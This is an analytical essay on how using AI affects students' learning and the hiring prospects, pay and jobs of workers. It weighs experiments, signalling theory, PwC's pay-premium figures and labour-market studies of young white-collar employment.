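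The programmers who worked by hand ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on finding errors. Yu and Moon connect such experiences with "productive failure", the finding that people often understand a subject better if they struggle with a problem before someone explains the solution. Smooth progress can be a sign that someone is learning little.

The learners also had different reasons to make an effort. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to work as quickly as possible, though they also told them there would be a quiz. The undergraduates could win more money by answering more questions correctly, and finishing early did not let them leave much sooner. They were also strong students, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4, and those with better grades and admission-test scores tended to gain more. Students with three other assignments due that week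 might well have used AI to finish faster. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes warn that AI could reduce learning overall if students mostly use it to avoid mental effort.

When they compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, they found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses were common when AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains were common when it acted as a coach. This pattern supports the explanation, but the experiments also differed in subject, age group and software.

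The tutoring version in Turkey provides stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned who used it and who used the ordinary chatbot. However, besides withholding solutions, the tutoring version had input from teachers, which probably made its hints more reliable than the chatbot's answers.

AI may also weaken people's willingness to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better at first, but when they had to continue without it, they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. If giving up becomes a habit, a student could also do worse in topics she never used AI for.

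### What a student gains by starting early

Using AI for longer does not by itself make a student good at it. Most of the Toronto students had probably already used it for schoolwork, yet their requests scored only 24% on average before the lesson. The score measures what Xiao and colleagues consider a good request, and a student can get useful help with a worse one. Still, six weeks after the 37-minute lesson, the average score was roughly double what it had been before, so someone who starts late could catch up on this part of the skill in an afternoon.

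An early start may help more with choosing tasks and directing agents, which people seem to learn by trying things and seeing them fail. A student who has watched an agent invent a source will check the next list of references more carefully. But some of what she learns about today's tools will be out of date by the time she graduates. No trial has measured how large the advantage of starting early is or how long it lasts.

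How much she can lose depends on which work she gives to AI. If AI solves her statistics problems for two years, she may get good homework marks and still not notice an impossible figure in a market report. The ability to spot such errors is much harder to pick up in an afternoon. She loses less if she uses AI to do work she has already mastered, such as formatting references, or to explain problems that she then solves herself.

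The economics student who has AI outline her essays could write the outline first and then ask AI for the strongest objection to it. She would practice both planning an argument and judging what AI produces. This would take her longer than asking for the whole outline, and classmates who do that might get the same grade or a better one on a take-home essay. The trials suggest that she would do better than they would in a supervised exam.

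## What AI skills are worth in hiring and pay

An employer can't tell directly from an application how well someone directs an AI agent or catches a wrong figure in its report. The employer has to infer these abilities from hiring signals, which are anything on the application that hints at them, such as a degree, a certificate or a listed skill. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI skills work as a signal. The most quoted figures for the extra pay associated with AI skills come from job advertisements and are far higher than estimates that compare similar workers.

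### Why a free claim should lose value

Michael Spence explained in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) how a qualification can raise pay even if it teaches nothing useful. This works if able people can get the qualification with less money, time or effort than others.

Suppose half the applicants for a one-year office job are able and would be worth £34,000 to the employer, while the other half would be worth £30,000. An employer who can't tell them apart offers everyone the average, £32,000. Then a company starts selling an AI course that has no bearing on the job. Passing it costs able applicants the equivalent of £1,500 in fees and effort, and costs the others £5,000. If employers now offer £34,000 to people with the certificate and £30,000 to people without it, the extra £4,000 makes the course worthwhile for the able applicants but not for the others. Only able applicants then get the certificate,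 so employers can keep relying on it.

Such signalling can leave everyone worse off. Able applicants would still take the course if it cost them £2,500, because without the certificate they would earn only £30,000. But they would have £31,500 left after paying for it, less than everyone earned before the course existed. The less able applicants would lose £2,000 each. This is a rat race like the one in the class where every student adopts AI and nobody ends up ahead. A course that also made people better at the job would create some value, which might outweigh the waste.

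Now suppose AI tools can do the course exercises, so anyone can get the certificate for £200. Everyone gets it, and employers go back to offering £32,000 because they can't tell applicants apart. But skipping the course is still risky if employers assume that people without the certificate are less able.

Able and less able applicants can both write "proficient with AI tools" on a CV for free, so the claim is probably weak evidence of ability. But applicants who exaggerate risk embarrassment if an interviewer asks for a demonstration, and they may lose the job later.

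Many people adjust their claims to what they think employers want. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) tracked changes to the LinkedIn profiles of US workers with at least 100 connections. Between 2020 and 2026, 19.2% of these workers edited the title or description of a job they had already left, typically more than four years earlier. After ChatGPT came out, the rate at which such edits added AI terms rose more than fivefold, though it has fallen in recent months. Some people may have been describing real AI work that they had not thought worth mentioning before, but an employer can't tell that from the profile.

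### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence that easy-to-produce signals lose value comes from cover letters, which AI has made much easier to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on certain paid plans a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job description. Employers could not see who had used it.

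The data include 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Cui and colleagues compared keywords to measure how closely each letter matched the job description. After the button appeared, the correlation between a close match and the employer contacting the applicant fell by 51%, and the correlation between a close match and a job offer fell by 79%.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are good at the job. Before AI, 20 applicants write tailored letters and 15 of them are good, so a tailored letter means a 75% chance of a good worker. Of the other 80, 25 are good, or 31%. Then 32 of these 80, including 10 good ones, start using AI to tailor their letters. Employers now receive 52 tailored letters, 25 of them from good workers, so the chance drops to 48%, even though the original 20 writers are as good as before.

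Using the tool still seems to have helped individual applicants. Cui and colleagues estimate that it raised their chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 7%, but the estimate is imprecise and the benefit faded after two months. The weakest writers improved their letters about twice as much as the best. Employers meanwhile relied slightly more on applicants' review scores from earlier jobs on the site. This hurts newcomers, who have no such scores and can no longer stand out as easily by writing a good letter.

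The study supports Spence's reasoning, but it does not measure the value of claiming AI skills. Tailoring a cover letter used to take effort, while adding a skill to a CV was always easy. Employers might still value the claim if they thought few people would lie about it.

### Recruiters choosing between two CVs

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, tested such claims directly. In August and September 2025 they recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, most of them in the UK and the US. Each person saw 10 to 15 pairs of fictitious CVs and chose which candidate from each pair they would interview.

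In most pairs of CVs, only one included AI skills. Some candidates listed the skills and mentioned them in their job descriptions. Others had an AI certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a technology company or a university. If recruiters ignored AI skills, they would choose each of two otherwise equal candidates half the time. Stephany and colleagues found that AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points overall.

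| Job | Chance that recruiters chose the candidate with AI skills | Recruiters whose comments on AI skills were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60% to 72% | 22% |
| Office assistant | 55% to 60% | 25% |
| Graphic designer | 50% to 62% | 44% |

The ranges cover the different ways of showing the skills. Merely listing them made almost no difference for graphic designers. Some recruiters may doubt that designers who rely on image generators are creative themselves.

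The results for office assistants are the most relevant to ordinary users. The assistants' AI skills included automated scheduling and prompt-writing for office tasks. Software engineers' CVs also mentioned machine-learning tools, so the larger effect for engineers partly reflects specialist AI skills.

AI skills also helped candidates whom recruiters were otherwise less likely to choose. When neither candidate had AI skills, recruiters chose a person of about 60 over one of about 32 in only 30% to 38% of pairs, depending on the job. Older candidates for office jobs who had an AI certificate were chosen about half the time.

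Certificates added little for most candidates. Stephany and colleagues say that office assistants without a degree were an exception, and that a university certificate clearly helped them more than just listing the skills, but their estimates only weakly support this. The certificate multiplied their odds of an interview by about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for listing the skills, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Certificates from LinkedIn and from companies helped less than listing the skills, multiplying the odds by 1.8 and 1.9. An office assistant without a degree would probably benefit from putting AI skills on her CV, but the experiment gives little reason to pay for a certificate.

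Spence's reasoning suggests that a claim that takes no effort to make should be worth much less than a certificate. Recruiters may not yet have noticed how many people make the claim, or may expect to check it at the interview. They may also have thought that a certificate takes little more effort, since someone can finish a short online course in a weekend. And because the candidates were fictitious, recruiters had nothing to lose by choosing one who had exaggerated.

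Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly valued AI skills more. They chose software engineers with these skills nearly 75% of the time, while recruiters who used AI once a month or less showed almost no preference for the skills in any of the three jobs. Using AI may teach recruiters to value the skills, but recruiters who already believed in the technology may also have been more likely to use it.

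The experiment probably overstates the value of AI skills. When the two candidates were otherwise equal, the one without AI skills had no other skill in their place, so recruiters may have preferred the other candidate just for having an extra skill. The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the study, which tested certificates from LinkedIn, a company Microsoft owns.

The advantage also depends on other applicants lacking the same skills. Only one candidate in each pair listed AI skills, and if both had, recruiters would have had no reason to prefer either. The experiment therefore supports the fear that applicants without AI skills will lose interviews to those who have them, but it does not show that more people would get interviews if everyone learned AI.

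### What real employers did

For *Do AI skills improve employment chances?* (2024), Danilov, Firpo and Niemann sent applications to 1,185 real entry-level vacancies in the UK between March and November 2021. They later released the study as a discussion paper, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* (2025). The fictitious applicants had a master's degree and one year of experience. A random half of the employers received a CV that also mentioned an online AI course and AI skills such as machine learning and IBM Watson.

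Employers invited 8.75% of the applicants with AI skills to an interview (52 invitations), compared with 7.28% of those without (43 invitations). Chance could easily produce this difference.

| Type of job | Interview rate with AI skills | Interview rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Engineering | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Human resources | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| Finance | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Logistics | 9.0% | 13.0% |
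| Information technology | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 applications. In marketing and engineering, the gap was statistically significant when Danilov and colleagues also counted other positive replies, such as requests to call back. But testing six types of job makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. It would also be odd if employers valued AI skills in marketing and held them against applicants in information technology.

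Danilov and colleagues then showed the CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, also recruited through Prolific. Nearly all noticed the AI skills, and 57% agreed that these skills would make a candidate significantly better at the job. They rated the candidate with AI skills higher on digital and cognitive skills, but slightly lower on social skills. When asked how many of 50 employers had invited each candidate, they guessed an average of 31 for the CV with AI skills and 29 for the one without. The real rate was about four in 50 for both.

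So people with hiring experience were far too optimistic about both candidates, even though they could earn a small bonus for a close guess. Survey respondents read one or two CVs carefully and can approve of both. A real employer may have a hundred applications for one vacancy, read each for a few seconds and stop after finding five good ones, and so may never notice an AI skill that impressed survey respondents.

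### Why the experiments disagree

The two results look further apart than they are, partly because they use different scales. Recruiters choosing between two CVs picked the one with AI skills 60% of the time, or three times for every two times they picked the other. If real employers had an equally strong preference, AI skills would multiply the odds of an interview by about 1.5. That would raise the interview rate in the British experiment from 7.3% to about 10.5%, or by about 3 percentage points.

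The British experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its estimate is a rise of 1.5 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 2 points to a rise of more than 4. The 8 to 15 points found by Stephany and colleagues would equal a rise of roughly 2.5 to 5.5 points here, so only the upper end of that range conflicts with the British result.

Timing probably matters too. In 2021, before ChatGPT, a logistics applicant who mentioned machine learning may have seemed to want a different career. By 2025, AI skills for an office job meant using tools that many employers had already bought. But timing can't explain everything, because another experiment found a very large effect before most employers had heard of ChatGPT.

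*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) reports an experiment with real economics students from an English university. Between August and December 2022, 1,338 firms each received two applications, one from a student who had taken a course on AI in business and one from a student who had taken a similar business course without AI. The students with AI training got an interview 52% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Most of the advantage came from large firms.

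However, only four students took part, two men and two women. Drydakis matched each pair on age, ethnicity, grades and other characteristics, but each student had their own application. If the students with AI training had more appealing letters, the same advantage would have appeared more than a thousand times. Drydakis had 85 managers rate the applications beforehand, and they considered the quality equal. Their ratings make a difference in style less likely, but they also make it harder to explain why real firms preferred one set so strongly. The experiment shows that some employers can respond strongly to AI training, but it does not reliably estimate the average effect.

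A much larger experiment could settle the question. In *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, Cao (2026) and four colleagues registered a plan to send employers 50,000 fictitious applications between February and August 2026. That many applications should make even a 1 percentage point rise in the callback rate detectable, and employers would be judging AI skills as they understand them now. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

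### What the 62% pay premium measures

PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) put the average AI pay premium at 62%, up from 57% a year earlier. A worker earning £35,000 might conclude that learning to use AI could raise their pay by £21,700 a year.

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, calculated the figure from job advertisements. PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) counts an advertisement as an AI job if it asks for at least one skill on a list compiled by Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements. PwC compares the average advertised pay of AI jobs with that of all other jobs in the same sector, then averages the differences across 16 sectors.

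PwC calls these "AI specialist jobs" and gives machine learning and prompt engineering as examples of the skills they require. Machine learning is a specialist skill, but many ordinary users write prompts, so the 62% figure mixes the pay of people who build AI with the pay of people who use it.

The comparison also controls for nothing except the sector. It does not compare lawyers with other lawyers, although PwC illustrates it with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. PwC notes that the method does not control for education, experience or location.

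Suppose a supermarket chain advertises 98 jobs in shops and warehouses at £25,000 and two jobs for machine-learning engineers at £60,000. PwC's method would give a 140% premium for AI skills, even though a cashier could not get a rise by learning to use a chatbot. PwC's results by sector show a similar pattern, with a premium of 118% in consumer markets, where most workers earn little, and 16% in government and the public sector.

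The British figures give another reason for doubt. PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) reported that the wage premium for AI skills had risen to 34.2%, from 11% in 2024. It also announced that wages for workers with these skills had tripled, but only the premium had. Even so, if pay in other jobs stayed the same, advertised pay in AI jobs would have had to rise by 21% in a year, and employers rarely raise pay that fast for the same work.

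A more likely explanation is that the mix of jobs counted as AI jobs has changed. PwC's *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026) reports that UK job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 112,000 to 180,000 in 2025, and that nearly all of the increase was in jobs that involve using AI rather than developing it. If a bank adds "experience with AI tools" to its advertisement for a manager on £90,000, that job now counts as an AI job and raises the average pay for AI jobs, even though the manager earns no more than before.

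PwC doesn't report how much of the jump came from such changes, and its methodology appendix doesn't cover the pay premium. But a figure that can triple in a year is unlikely to measure what one person would gain by learning a skill. It also describes only a small part of the job market, since 2.2% of British advertisements asked for AI skills in 2025. Other employers may expect these skills without mentioning them, but PwC counts their jobs as non-AI jobs in its comparison.

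### Computers and pencils

Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1990s. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger found from American surveys from the 1980s that people who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than those who did not, even after he adjusted for differences such as education and experience. This pay gap looked like a reward for knowing how to use a computer.

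John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested that interpretation in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997). They found a similar computer premium in three large German surveys and made the same calculation for other office tools. People who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils at work also earned considerably more than people who did not, as did people who worked sitting down.

Almost every adult can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for it. Higher pay among pencil users must come from other reasons that people who write at work tend to have better-paid jobs, which the surveys did not fully record. Higher pay among computer users could have the same explanation.

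Even so, employers in the 1980s may well have paid more for computer skills, because far fewer people could use a computer than a pencil. DiNardo and Pischke showed only that this kind of comparison can produce a wage premium even where employers don't reward the skill.

The same problem affects comparisons between AI users and non-users, because AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already, as Gallup found. PwC's comparison is more exposed to this problem than Krueger's, because Krueger adjusted for education and experience. AI skills may also come to resemble pencil skills if nearly everyone learns them. People who use AI at work might then still earn more than those who don't, but learning to use it would not raise anyone's pay.

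### Comparing like with like

Estimates of the premium are smaller when the comparison is stricter. Stephany and colleagues cite research by Bone and others in which advertised pay is about 20% higher for jobs requiring AI skills than for comparable positions. Koll, Li and Tavares compare pay within the same firm and occupation, and find that new skills bring 2% to 4% more. Their estimate covers new skills in general, so AI skills alone could be worth more or less. For the worker on £35,000, a 2% to 4% premium would be £700 to £1,400 a year rather than £21,700.

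That comparison may be too strict. If an accountant learns to use AI and then moves to a firm that pays all its accountants 10% more, comparing her with her new colleagues will miss most of her gain. In Drydakis's experiment, employers who invited students with AI training to interview offered about 10% more pay than those who invited the other students, though this result, too, comes from only four students.

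Another approach is to follow the same workers over time and see whether their pay rises after they start using AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official earnings records. The method compares changes in pay rather than levels, so the result would not be distorted if people who took up chatbots already earned more.

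Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings, and their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% two years after the arrival of ChatGPT. They reached the same conclusion when they compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

| Source | What it compares | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | Advertisements with and without AI skills in the same sector | 62% |
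| Bone and others | Advertisements with AI skills and comparable ones without | About 20% |
| Koll, Li and Tavares | New skills within the same firm and occupation | 2% to 4% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Changes in Danish workers' earnings after chatbots arrived | No significant effect, at most 2% |

These studies cover different countries, years and skills, so stricter comparisons may not explain the whole decline. The Danish study, for example, measured the effect of using chatbots, not of being especially good with them. A small group of skilled users could have earned noticeably more without raising the average by 2%.

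A common reply to the Danish results is that collective bargaining keeps pay fixed in Denmark. If a union and an employers' association have set the pay for a job until next year, a worker who becomes more productive this month will not earn more for it this month. The same skill might then pay more in the United States, where employers can reward individuals more freely.

The reply is strongest for public employees such as teachers. Many private-sector agreements in Denmark set only minimum terms and leave pay to negotiation within the firm, so a software developer can ask for a rise or move to a competitor. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations. They also found no effect on recorded hours, so workers do not seem to have taken the benefit as shorter hours instead.

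A simpler explanation is that chatbots saved too little time to raise pay much. The Danish workers reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Even if employers had passed on the full value of that time, pay would have risen by only about 3%, and employers normally keep part of such a gain.

The benefits could be larger with newer tools. Microsoft engineers who took up AI agents in early 2026 completed an estimated 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, which would give an employer much more to share with workers. But how much of that gain goes into a worker's pay depends on how easily the employer could find someone else with the same skill. If a developer is one of only three at her firm who can direct agents well, she can ask for a rise, but her position will be weaker once the other forty developers have learned to do it too.

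## The argument that a person who uses AI will take your job

"AI won't take your job, it's somebody using AI that will take your job," the economist Richard Baldwin told the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in 2023, according to Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024). This has become the most familiar version of the fear of falling behind at work, in which the threat to workers is other people's skills rather than the software itself.

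The idea is older than ChatGPT. In November 2017, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told a radiology conference in Chicago that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*. He was answering the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had predicted a year earlier that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. Langlotz meant to reassure his colleagues that the profession would survive. Mok's *It's not AI that is going to take your job* reports that Baldwin, also optimistic, expected AI to help average workers most.

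Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, made the idea more of a warning. According to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), he told an audience that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI" and advised everyone to start using it. He had just said that some jobs would disappear and others would appear, a qualification that the popular version leaves out. Angelo (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI* that Huang was still making the argument in April 2026. He could be right even though Nvidia earns more when more people use AI.

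The argument needs four premises, and each could fail.

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People who use AI produce more | They spend the time they save on correcting the AI's mistakes |
| Employers can see this and act on it | Managers can't tell who uses AI well, or reward the wrong thing |
| The advantage lasts | Others catch up, or newer tools need less skill |
| The work goes to AI users | Employers need fewer people, whatever their skills |

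### Whether AI users have a lasting advantage

There is good evidence that AI users produce more, at least in some jobs. Trials with chatbots from 2023 and earlier found large gains on particular tasks, often for the least experienced workers. Today's tools can do much more, as the rise in output among Microsoft's engineers suggests.

Outside programming, much of the evidence comes from workers' own estimates. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an update of their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report that in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers saved more than an hour a day. Such estimates can be too high. The paper cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. But 85% of the Danish chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, so their employers probably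 benefited.

It is less certain that employers recognise good users. Recruiters in an experiment preferred CVs that listed AI skills, but chatbot users in Denmark earned no more than they would have without the tools. Employers may also reward frequent use rather than skill. In The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, Jim Harter of Gallup suggests that some may be watching how often staff prompt a chatbot. The insurance analyst who logs in only because his manager counts logins would look skilled by that measure.

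Skilled users could also lose their lead quickly, because part of the skill is easy to learn and part soon goes out of date. In the same talk where he gave his warning, Huang called AI "one of the easiest to use technologies in history". If he is right, a worker who has fallen behind should be able to catch up fairly soon.

### How many analysts a firm needs

Even if AI users have a lasting advantage, there may be fewer jobs for them to compete for. Suppose a research firm has 100 analysts who write 100 reports a month, and AI makes each of them 25% more productive. If clients still want 100 reports, the firm needs only 80 analysts. If clients want 10% more reports, it needs 88. All 100 analysts keep their jobs only if demand rises by 25%.

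Demand may rise because the reports become cheaper. Each report now takes 20% less of an analyst's time, so the firm might cut its price by 20%. If clients keep spending the same amount, they will buy 25% more reports, which is just enough to keep everyone employed. If they spend more, the firm will need to hire.

In his talk, Langlotz illustrated growing demand with bank tellers, whose number in the United States rose almost in step with the number of cash machines. He argued that this happened because the machines let banks offer more services. Radiologists could likewise stay busy if faster readings led doctors to order more scans. But a company that must file one set of accounts a year won't file more if accountants become cheaper.

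The firm may choose which analysts to keep by their skill with AI. Suppose only 60 of the 100 use AI, and clients still want 100 reports. The 60 users write 75 reports, so the firm needs only 25 of the remaining 40 to write the rest and dismisses the other 15. Those 15 lose their jobs to people who use AI, as Huang warned.

Yet if the other 40 had learned to use AI in time, the firm would have needed only 80 analysts, and 20 people would have lost their jobs instead of 15. If the firm had dismissed people at random, the risk for each of the 40 would have fallen from 37.5% to 20%, while the risk for each of the original 60 would have risen from zero to 20%. Each analyst has good reason to learn AI, but as a group they lose more jobs when everyone does. The firm and its clients benefit because the same reports cost less to produce.

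The firm may not have to dismiss anybody. If ten analysts retire or resign each year, it can shrink from 100 analysts to 80 in two years by not replacing them. The 20 people it would have hired lose out instead, and some of them may be better with AI than anyone at the firm.

### Fewer openings for young workers

American payroll records suggest that something similar is happening to young workers. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Its August 2026 update covers data up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up.

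Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in the three least exposed groups it rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%.

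The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and the drop has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If AI users were pushing out large numbers of young colleagues, one would expect the opposite.

The decline in young workers' employment also seems to depend on the type of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it, and found the decline concentrated in the first group. An applicant can't change this by learning to use AI well, though she may improve her chances of getting one of the remaining openings. The payroll records don't show which workers use AI, so they can't be used to check whether skilled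 users got more of those openings.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a US household survey, also found a decline in young workers' jobs. The decline was concentrated in office support and customer service. Young people's unemployment rate in these occupations did not rise, which again suggests that fewer of them were entering these occupations. The study did not find a decline in the technical occupations where AI had advanced most. But Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that recent graduates in computer science and related fields now face a job market as tough as in a major recession. The survey may have missed a decline among programmers because it includes few people in each occupation, or the decline may have come later.

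White-collar employment as a whole also looks low. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

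The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend and on which jobs count as white-collar. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon assumes that employment in a group of white-collar industries would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019, and estimates that about 3 million jobs are missing. This figure is the gap between that trend and actual employment, not a count of vacancies that employers withdrew. Anything besides AI that slowed white-collar hiring after the pandemic, such as higher interest rates, would also add to the gap.

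### How much of the decline AI explains

The payroll results weaken when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education. Among firms with records going back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9.1 points when the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also adjust for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, it falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

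Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates, rather than AI, could explain part of the gap. But adjusting for this could hide some of AI's effect. If AI mainly replaces knowledge learned from books and lectures, it will hurt graduates first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a weak graduate market alone would not explain.

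Timing is another reason for doubt. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the risk of unemployment for exposed workers started to rise before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that trends diverged earlier, especially during the pandemic. They reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to others, and that the later decline took them below it. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

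Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs also declined in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, but at least until the end of 2024, the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. If AI were the cause, employers who adopt it should be the ones hiring fewer young people. Young workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that, or less than a quarter, based on the largest effect consistent with the data.

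The Danish data end before AI agents became common at work, so the effect could have grown since. Some employers, whether or not they had adopted AI, may also have stopped hiring because they expected it to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility, which their comparison of adopters with other workplaces would not detect.

In the same data, Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not grow faster than the others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2% in total hours worked. These results do not support another reading of the slogan, that a worker could lose her job, even if she is skilled herself, because a rival firm full of AI users takes her employer's customers.

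### Lower pay in exposed jobs

AI could also lower the pay of workers who keep their jobs. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared US occupations with high and low exposure to AI in industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, median hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by 4.9% in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th. The researchers found no detectable difference in employment.

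The gap is larger for new jobs. By June 2026 it was 8.7% in advertised pay and 10.8% in estimated starting pay. For junior positions, the gap in starting pay was about 7.5% on the same exposure scale, while for senior positions it was small enough to be due to chance. Junior workers over 40 also lost ground, so being junior seems to matter more here than being young.

Exposed workers also became less likely to move straight to another employer. The annual rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Workers with fewer outside offers have less power to negotiate a rise, which could help explain how pay fell without a wave of layoffs.

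Learning AI can raise an individual's pay even while pay falls for the group. Azar and colleagues found that workers who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than comparable workers who did not. Yet starting pay fell in the parts of the labour market where those skills became more common. Suppose starting pay for people without AI skills drops from $60,000 to $55,000, while people with them get 8% more, or $59,400. Each applicant still gains $4,400 by learning AI, but even those who learn it earn less than the original $60,000. The researchers caution that people who list these skills may differ in other ways, so neither result shows the effect of learning AI.

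The size of the pay decline is uncertain. Azar and colleagues give more weight to some occupations to make the more and less exposed ones easier to compare. Without this weighting, their average estimate from official wage data is about a quarter as large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using payroll data, found that employment changed but base pay did not.

Davis's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. The pay gap between an occupation's experienced and new workers did matter. Experienced workers earn 40% more than new ones in the median occupation, and more than twice as much in some, such as law.

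Among occupations where experience brings no extra pay, those one standard deviation more exposed to AI had wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Among occupations where experience is especially well paid, the same difference in exposure went with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis suggests that AI can replace textbook knowledge but makes knowledge gained on the job more valuable. A lawyer with 20 years of practice may get more done with AI because she knows which of its arguments a judge would reject, while a new graduate offers mostly knowledge that AI can already supply.

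Average pay can also rise because employers stop hiring beginners. Suppose a software firm has five junior programmers on $60,000 and five senior ones on $120,000, for an average of $90,000. If three juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $103,000 without anyone getting a raise. This may explain part of what Davis found in computer systems design, where employment has fallen by 5% since late 2022 but average weekly pay has risen by 16.7%, more than twice the national increase. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found that this kind of change in the mix of workers accounted for the rise in average pay it observed.

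Davis disagrees with Azar and colleagues about whether exposure to AI lowers pay on average, but both find that people in junior or entry-level jobs do worse than experienced workers. The slogan leaves out this difference. A graduate who is excellent with AI may have a harder time than a senior colleague who has barely tried it.

### Whether non-users lose their jobs first

James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, from Gallup, provides the best direct comparison of U.S. workers who were unemployed after a layoff with those who had jobs. Among those laid off, 62% had used AI at work once a year or less, versus 50% of those with jobs. The odds of being in the laid-off group were therefore about 1.6 times as high for people who used AI this rarely as for everyone else.

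The gap was wider in the technology industry. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that Gallup used a model to estimate the probability of being laid off, which was about 6% for tech workers who used AI at least monthly and 18% for the rest. The February 2026 survey covered more than 23,000 workers, but only 660 had been laid off. About 13% of these came from technology, so the threefold difference is based on fewer than 100 laid-off tech workers.

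Gallup adjusted for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff, but evidently not for occupation. If a technology company closes its events department, it will lay off people who had little use for AI and would have lost their jobs even if they had used it every day. AI users may also have been more valued employees to begin with. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that this difference predated chatbots.

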